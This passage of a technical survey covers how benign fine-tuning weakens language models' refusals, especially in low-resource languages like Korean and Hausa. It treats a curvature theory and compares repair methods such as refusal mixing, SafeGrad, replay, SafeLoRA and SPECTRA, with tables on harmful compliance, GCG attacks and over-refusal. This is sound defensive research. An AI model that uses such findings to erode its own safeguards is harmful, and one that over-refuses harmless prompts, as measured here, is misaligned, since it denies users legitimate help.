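The random updates had no detectable effect on safety, so the size of the change can't explain the damage, and its direction must matter. The random updates didn't reduce the task score either. This shows that changing the weights in most directions makes little difference to anything the team measured, not that refusals are unusually robust or fragile.

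The quarter-strength update helps test another version of forgetting, in which refusals weaken because the whole model gets worse. Over three seeds, it raised the flagged share in Korean by 4.0 points with no detectable loss of task skill. But when the team subtracted the increase on harmless prompts to account for the new style's effect on the guard, the remaining 3.2 points could not be distinguished from zero. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that safety can decline before general ability does.

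A second experiment is more convincing. The team fine-tuned Tiny Aya to write one-sentence news summaries, using 400 examples each in English, Korean and Chinese. The model became much better at the task, partly by writing shorter summaries. The flagged share of its answers to harmful Korean requests still rose by 4.5 points, while the share for harmless Korean requests didn't change. The loss of safety therefore didn't depend on the fine-tune failing. However, the model's general task score fell by 0.45, so some overall damage remains possible.

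### The curvature theory

If refusals depend on only a few directions in the weights, it is surprising that training on harmless data moves the weights along them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. In a model with $n$ weights and $d$ sensitive directions, a random update has on average only $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, that is about one part in 3 million. This fits the finding that random updates to Tiny Aya were harmless, but real training updates aren't random.

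The argument has four steps:

1. **Safety is steep in a few directions.** Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights. For small changes, the loss of safety is about $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's answers to safety-related prompts respond to each change. A few directions have large values, and moving along the others costs almost nothing.
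2. **The first updates avoid those directions.** Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. Springer and colleagues assume that it has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so an early check would suggest that training is safe.
3. **The path bends.** The gradient changes as the weights move, because the surface of the fine-tuning loss is curved. After training for a short time $t$, the change in the weights is about

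$$\Delta\theta\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The $t$ term has no component in the sensitive directions, but the $t^2$ term may. If it does, movement into those directions grows with the square of training time.

4. **The harm is the square of that movement.** The formula in the first step squares the change in the weights, so the loss of safety grows with $(t^2)^2=t^4$.

An invented model with two weights shows how this works. Let $x$ be a weight that helps with the new task and $y$ a weight on which refusals depend, both starting at zero. Suppose that the fine-tuning loss is

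$$L(x,y)=-x-c\,xy$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. At the start, changing $y$ has no effect on this loss, so training changes only $x$. Once $x$ has grown, increasing $y$ helps too, and training begins to push it. After a short time, $x\approx t$ and $y\approx ct^2/2$. If the loss of safety is $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how steep safety is in that direction, it equals $\lambda c^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time makes $y$ four times as large and the loss of safety 16 times as large.

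If the first updates had pointed partly toward $y$, movement in that direction would have grown in proportion to $t$ and the harm in proportion to $t^2$, so doubling the training time would have made the harm only four times as large. The fourth power therefore describes training that appears unrelated to safety at first but does damage at an increasing rate once its updates start to turn toward $y$.

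The proof assumes that the starting model is perfectly trained for safety, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions would suffice. It applies only to early training with very small steps. It also requires the $t^2$ term to point into the sensitive directions, which depends on the model and the data. They call the loss of safety inevitable, but it is inevitable only under these conditions.

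Their experiments support parts of the theory but don't test the fourth power. They found that a few directions did dominate the Fisher matrix, and they calculated how far each finished fine-tune had moved along the sensitive directions. With full training, this score mostly separated more damaging datasets from less damaging ones, but the separation wasn't clear with LoRA. The score also can't show whether the movement began with the first update or came from curvature. Measuring the curvature term directly would take too much computation.

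Some of the results don't fit the claim of inevitability or the team's statement that every fine-tune made its model more harmful. In the team's table, Llama-3.2-3B had an average harmfulness score of 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either chat summaries or mathematics.

The scaled updates in Tiny Aya provide a rough outside check of the first step. If harm grew with the square of the change, a quarter of the update should cause one-sixteenth of the harm, or about 0.9 points. The measured rise was 3.8 points, closer to one quarter of the full effect. The comparison isn't decisive, because a guard's flagged rate is a different measure from the loss of safety in the theory, and applying a quarter of an update isn't the same as stopping a quarter of the way through training.

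Rarity has no special role in the theory, but it could matter if it made the loss steeper. If the loss on a rare dataset were twice as steep everywhere, training on it would be equivalent to training for twice as long, and the early harm would be 16 times as large. In practice, the optimizers used for language models largely adjust for gradient size, so the difference should be much smaller. Nobody has measured the curvature term for a low-resource language.

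### Which explanations survive

Complete forgetting is the least plausible of the four, because it can't easily explain why models still recognize harm or why changing only the final layers has such a large effect. Partial forgetting remains possible, particularly after long training or in a model whose general abilities have also declined. Displacement has the best support, because it is the only explanation that researchers have tested by intervening in models after harmless fine-tuning. Shallow safety training plausibly explains why the displaced signal is so easy to overcome. The late switch is still a hypothesis about answers in newly learned languages. The curvature theory could be true alongside any of these, since it describes how training reaches the sensitive weights, not how that affects refusals.

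None of this evidence shows that rare data is especially damaging. To test for such an effect, a team could fine-tune one copy of a model on Hausa and another on Spanish, then give both copies and the starting model the same harmful and harmless prompts in Hausa, Spanish and English. For each language, the team would measure how well the activations separate the two kinds of prompt and how strongly the harmful ones activate the refusal direction. If only the Hausa copy has lost the separation, forgetting becomes a more plausible effect of rare data. If both copies have kept it but the refusal signal has weakened more in the Hausa copy, the rare data has caused more displacement. If both have changed by the same amount and refusals have still fallen most in Hausa, the likely cause is that refusal in Hausa was already weak before fine-tuning.

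## Limiting and repairing the loss of safety behavior

A team can limit the damage from a fine-tune without knowing exactly what caused it, by training more gently, adding refusals to the training data, or repairing the model afterwards. Adding refusals has the best evidence, but it usually makes the model refuse more harmless requests too. Almost all the evidence comes from English and other well-resourced languages.

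### Gentler training

The easiest remedy is to change the training settings. When Guan and colleagues trained on their outlier examples, harmfulness rose to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded 0.00005, so they suggest a lower rate. Hawkins and colleagues saw a similar benefit from their milder LoRA setting in English tests of Gemma-3-1B.

Gentler training doesn't always help. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh and colleagues varied the settings for Tiny Aya, whose task score was 6.32 out of 7 before fine-tuning:

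| Settings | Rise in flagged answers, Korean | Rise in flagged answers, English | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings (learning rate 0.0002, 3 epochs) | 14.1 points | 0.0 points | −0.38 |
| Half the learning rate | 13.1 points | 2.1 points | −0.61 |
| Double the learning rate | 16.5 points | 3.1 points | −0.39 |
| Half the epochs | 21.0 points | 4.8 points | −0.66 |
| Double the epochs | 11.3 points | 1.4 points | −0.35 |

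Halving the learning rate or the number of epochs made the model worse at its task without making it clearly safer. Each row comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both the main learning rate and the halved one were above the level at which Guan and colleagues saw a plateau, so a much larger cut might have done more. But safe learning rates differ between models and training methods, so 0.00005 may not suit another team's setup.

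Stopping fine-tuning early can be the worst choice, because safety can dip before a model has fully learned its task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this pattern, with accuracy generally highest after the fifth and last epoch. A team should save the model after every epoch, discard the versions that haven't learned the task, and compare the safety of the rest.

### Mixing refusals into the data

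A team can also add refusals of harmful requests to the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues gave 72 harmful prompts, which they had kept out of their tests, to the original Tiny Aya and saved 47 answers that the guard labeled as safe refusals (18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese). They added either one or five copies of each answer to their 1,800 harmless examples.

They also used the same 47 refusals in SafeGrad, a method that alters training steps that conflict with safety. At each step, the method compares the gradient for the new task, $g_{\text{task}}$, with the gradient for the refusals, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If they point in partly opposite directions, learning the task would make the refusals less likely. The usual correction subtracts the conflicting part:

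$$g'_{\text{task}}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

The corrected gradient is at right angles to $g_{\text{safe}}$, so a small enough step along it leaves the loss on those refusals almost unchanged. The loss on refusals outside the set may still rise.

The table gives averages over the two training seeds the team used to compare the methods. The over-refusal columns use the harmless XSTest prompts.

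| Version of Tiny Aya | Flagged answers, Korean | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, Korean | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 6.32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.87 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 5.87 |
| One copy of the refusals | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% | 5.90 |
| Five copies of the refusals | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.88 |

Five copies brought the Korean rate almost back to its starting level, but English over-refusal rose by more than 5 points. SafeGrad left over-refusal almost unchanged, but its Korean rate over all three seeds stayed 4.4 points above the start (interval 1.4 to 7.3). A single copy was a poor compromise in this experiment because it added nearly as much English over-refusal as five copies and reduced the Korean rate no more than SafeGrad did.

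The refusals came from the same collection as the test prompts, which could make all three methods look better than they are. On 200 harmful prompts from a different collection, SafeGrad still lowered the Korean rate by 7.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and mixing in five copies lowered it by 8.5. Nobody read the repaired models' answers. The guard may react to explicit refusal phrases, so some of the advantage of mixing over SafeGrad could be a scoring error.

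The trade-off also varied with the task and the model. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya to summarize news, five copies of the refusals removed the Korean rise without making the summaries worse, while SafeGrad made no detectable difference. In IBM's Granite model, SafeGrad brought the Korean rate below its starting level but raised English over-refusal from 9.6% to about 24%. A team should therefore try both methods on its own model. Neither takes much longer than ordinary training. SafeGrad added about 14% to the time, and five copies added 235 short examples.

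### Replay and other continual-learning methods

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. Many of its methods use replay, which means mixing stored examples of an old task into the training for a new one. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues treated safety as the old task and compared six methods:

- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** adds a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$, for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its safe value. $F_i$ estimates how much that weight matters for safety, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
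- **Learning without forgetting (LwF)** keeps the model's internal activations on the new data close to those of the safe model. It needs no safety examples.
- **A-GEM** stores safety examples and corrects conflicting gradients with the formula above.
- **Dark experience replay (DER)** stores safety examples together with the safe model's logits, the raw scores it gave to every possible next token. During fine-tuning, it penalizes any change in those scores.
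- **Refresh learning** replays stored refusals and adds a small unlearning step before each ordinary one.
- **MagMax** merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever change was larger, the one from safety training or the one from fine-tuning.

DER adds the second term below to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, where $x$ is a stored prompt with its refusal, $z$ the stored logits and $f_\theta(x)$ the current ones:

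$$L_{\text{DER}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\right]$$

Alssum and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on harmless data for mathematics, movie-review sentiment or Python code. Each cell shows the average share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, followed by its accuracy on the new task.

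| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
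| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |

When the training data was harmless, the three methods that replayed or consulted stored safety examples kept unsafe answers below 2% on every task. Alssum and colleagues rate DER best overall, but on this data A-GEM was about as safe and kept slightly more task accuracy. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, DER was safer, with 1.7% to 5.9% of answers unsafe, compared with 6.8% to 16.6% for A-GEM.

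The team measured over-refusal only in the runs with harmful data. After DER, the models refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1% to 3% after LwF.

These results may be better than most users would get, because the stored examples came from the dataset that had taught the model to refuse. Someone who fine-tunes a released chat model usually has to replay safety examples from another source.

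### Copying the starting model or teaching it to refuse

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, by George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado, tests replay under those more realistic conditions. They fine-tuned two chat models in sequence on Python code, summaries of German news and science questions. For replay, they used 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers, all from a public dataset.

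They compared three versions of replay. Plain replay trains the model to write the stored answers, DER trains it only to keep its original logits on them, and DER++ does both. The table shows final results averaged over three task orders. The last column uses harmless prompts designed to be especially easy to mistake for harmful ones.

| Model | Version | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, harder set |
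|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starting model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Plain replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | DER | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | DER++ | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Plain replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | DER | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
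| | DER++ | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

DER mostly preserved the starting model's behavior. That worked well for Llama, which had been fairly safe, although Llama also continued to refuse most of the harder harmless prompts. Mistral answered half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and nearly half after DER.

The same would probably happen in a low-resource language. If a model answers 40% of harmful requests in Hausa before fine-tuning, DER would at best keep the rate near 40%. Plain replay could make the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, but the model might also refuse many ordinary Hausa requests. The choice between the two methods depends on how often the model answers harmful requests in that language before fine-tuning.

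Including more harmless prompts in the stored examples can reduce over-refusal. In two of the Mistral runs, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado increased the share of harmless prompts from 30% to 50%. Over-refusal on the harder set fell by 11 to 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by only 1 to 6 points. Task scores stayed similar under every method, so checking them alone would not have revealed the over-refusal.

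The order of the tasks also mattered. Llama complied with 10.4% of harmful requests after training on science questions first, but with 47.7% on average when the science questions came last. A team that fine-tunes a model repeatedly has to rerun its safety tests each time, because passing them after training on a dataset doesn't mean that dataset is safe to add later. With DER++, the final compliance rate stayed below its starting level in all six task orders, at 6% to 9% for Mistral and 1% to 2% for Llama.

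### Repairing a finished model

A team that already has a fine-tuned model can try to repair its weights instead of training again. The simplest repair is to average the weights with those of the starting model. For a LoRA fine-tune, this is the same as applying only part of the update. The scaled-down updates to Tiny Aya did less damage, but that fine-tune had made the model worse at its task, so the test couldn't measure how much of a useful new skill would survive.

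In the continual-learning comparison, models merged with MagMax still gave many unsafe answers after mathematics training, and they lost more programming skill than models trained with any other method except EWC.

SafeLoRA is more selective. It needs no safety examples, only the published weights of the chat model and of the base model it came from. The difference between them, $V=W_{\text{chat}}-W_{\text{base}}$, serves as a rough map of what the developer's later training changed. From it, the method builds a matrix

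$$P=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

in which the denominator measures the overall size of $V$. Wherever a fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ differs too much in direction from $P\,\Delta W$, the method replaces it with $P\,\Delta W$. A threshold sets how much is too much.

When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to their finished models, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on the harder set rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's compliance didn't fall at the same threshold, but at the strictest threshold, in one task order, it fell from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to where it had started. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how much task skill the models kept.

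Chhabra and colleagues refined the repair they had tried on their medical model, which builds the original chat model's refusal direction $r$ into a layer of the fine-tuned one. The refined method, SPECTRA, first records which parts of the layer's output are most active when the model responds to harmful prompts. If $\Pi$ keeps only those parts and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair, each weight matrix $W$ becomes

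$$W'=W+\alpha\,rr^\top\Pi W$$

Where the layer used to output $h$, it now outputs $h+\alpha\,(r^\top\Pi h)\,r$. Harmful prompts activate the parts that $\Pi$ keeps, so the added term should push them strongly toward refusal and push harmless prompts only weakly.

The table shows how often five specialist models complied with harmful requests, before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuned model | Requests specific to the profession | Requests with a GCG attack |
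|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama-2 7B, legal | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama-2 7B, financial | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, financial | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

Both Gemma models improved greatly, but the legal and financial Llama models remained easy to attack. Scores on specialist tests changed by about 3 points at most. The largest loss on a general test was 5 points, in the financial Gemma model.

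SPECTRA raised false refusals by no more than 1.3 points, while SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers, raised them by 11 to 19 points in the same comparison. SPECTRA's developers reported these figures and tuned their method separately for each model. They also measured false refusals on ordinary instructions, which models seldom mistake for harmful ones. XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, would be a harder and more useful test.

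A team can also leave the weights unchanged and correct the model as it answers. *HyperSafe* (2026) does this with an extra network that is 3% to 4% of the model's size. LoRA fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, and the method cut it to below 1% while keeping task accuracy within a point. This repair protects only people who use the model with the extra network, so it does little good if the team publishes the weights for others to run.

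### When safety data in the language is missing or poor

Refusals in one language can help protect safety behavior in another. Nikkumbh and colleagues used 47 refusals, none of them in Swahili. Ordinary fine-tuning had made Tiny Aya refuse fewer harmful Swahili requests, but after SafeGrad its refusal rate was 4.6 points higher than at the start. When the team rechecked the Swahili answers in English translation, about 17% were flagged after SafeGrad, nearly the same share as for the starting model. Both measurements suggest that the protection carried over to Swahili, although nobody checked the translations. Similarly, Azmi and colleagues found that safety training in formal Indonesian also made a model safer in Javanese and Sundanese.

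A team could therefore begin with refusals in languages the model handles well, then add some in the target language, though it may not need many. In a test on mathematics data that included harmful examples, Alssum and colleagues cut DER's stored examples from 250 to 50, and unsafe answers rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A native speaker could check 50 Hausa examples in a day or so.

Those examples are harder to collect from the model itself when it seldom refuses in the language. Given the same kind of prompts, Granite produced 16 usable refusals in English and only 7 in Korean. For Hausa, a team may have to ask native speakers to write the examples.

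Training a model on a stronger model's safe answers can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three smaller models on answers by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to Deng and colleagues' harmful requests.

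| Model | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three rates rose after training on the full set, although repeated runs showed that Llama's rise could be due to chance. A judge model classed a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline, such as careful discussions of a dangerous subject. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, two of the models became safer than they were before training. The smaller size of the dataset may explain part of the improvement, because they didn't test a random selection of the same size. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 4 to 9 points with either dataset. Training on the full set still didn't improve safety when they changed the learning rate or the number of epochs.

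The harm in Qwen3-8B was greatest in low-resource languages, where unsafe answers rose from 8.0% to 14.1%. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were unusable. After training, that share fell by about 10 points and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount, even though the training data contained no Swahili. Safety data can make a model more fluent without teaching it to refuse, so a team has to test a model after safety training as it would after any other fine-tune.

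Real local text may be better than translations. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used posts from Singaporean forums to make a model safer in Singlish, an English creole. GPT-4o wrote refusals to the toxic prompts using a list of harmful Singlish terms. The team trained on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless, and compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labeled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers.

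| Training | Toxic answers | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

DPO made the model refuse most harmless prompts because its examples all concerned toxic prompts and nothing in them discouraged the model from refusing everything. KTO could also learn from good answers to harmless prompts. When the team removed those answers, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then KTO refused 30.6% of harmless prompts. Whatever method a team uses, its safety data should include harmless requests with helpful answers.

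Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction. The remaining 8.7% may be mostly labeling error. The model refused 99.6% of the toxic prompts, so nearly all of the answers labeled toxic must also have been labeled refusals. Someone would have to read them to find out which label was wrong.

The study doesn't compare local text with translations, so it can't show that local text caused the improvement. Shen and colleagues gained little from translated safety data, but they used an older model and languages much further from English. Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, so the same method might help less in Hausa.

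A team with no safety data in the language can still try repairs such as SPECTRA and SafeLoRA. It can also screen its training data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) limited the damage by leaving out examples with large gradients. Nobody has tested SPECTRA in a low-resource language, and it might work poorly in Hausa because harmful Hausa prompts may not activate the parts of the layer that it strengthens. Ivanova's results in Bashkir and Tajik are more encouraging, since adding the English refusal direction roughly halved compliance in both languages.

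### When to release, retrain or abandon the model

Before seeing any results, a team should set four limits: a maximum rate of harmful answers in each language its users will write in, a maximum rise in that rate from the starting model, a maximum rise in over-refusal, and a minimum improvement on the task. The right limits depend on the use. A public chatbot for teenagers needs stricter ones than a tool that helps ten engineers write Racket.

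The team should compare the limits with the upper end of each interval, not just the average. For example, after ordinary fine-tuning, the flagged share of Tiny Aya's English answers rose by 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8. The change isn't statistically detectable, but if the limit were a rise of 3 points, the model would narrowly fail, because a larger rise is still plausible. More test prompts would narrow the interval.

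| Test results | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every language is within the limits, and native speakers who read a blinded sample agree | Release |
| The guard reports a rise, but nobody has checked it in that language | Have native speakers read the answers before deciding |
| The model is better at its task but answers more harmful requests | Return to the starting model and retrain with refusals mixed in |
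| Harmful answers are within the limits, but over-refusal is too high | Retrain with fewer refusals and more helpful answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous |
| The starting model was already over the limit in one language | Add safety training in that language, or don't offer the model in it |
| Repairs either leave harmful answers above the limit or remove the improvement on the task | Abandon the fine-tune |

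For example, in the news-summary version of Tiny Aya with five copies of the refusals, the Korean rate changed by −1.1 points from the starting model (interval −3.4 to 1.1), which is within the 3-point limit. English over-refusal rose by 9.5 points (interval 6.0 to 13.2). If the team's limit for that rise is 5 points, it should add harmless examples to the refusals, retrain, and repeat all the tests.

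A team that retrains a model ten times and releases the version with the best safety score may have picked one that scored well by chance. The team should keep one set of harmful prompts unused until the end and test only the final candidate on it.

A team that abandons a fine-tune can sometimes continue the project by keeping the starting model and putting reference text or worked examples in its prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the prompted model still needs a safety test, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers in an invented language.
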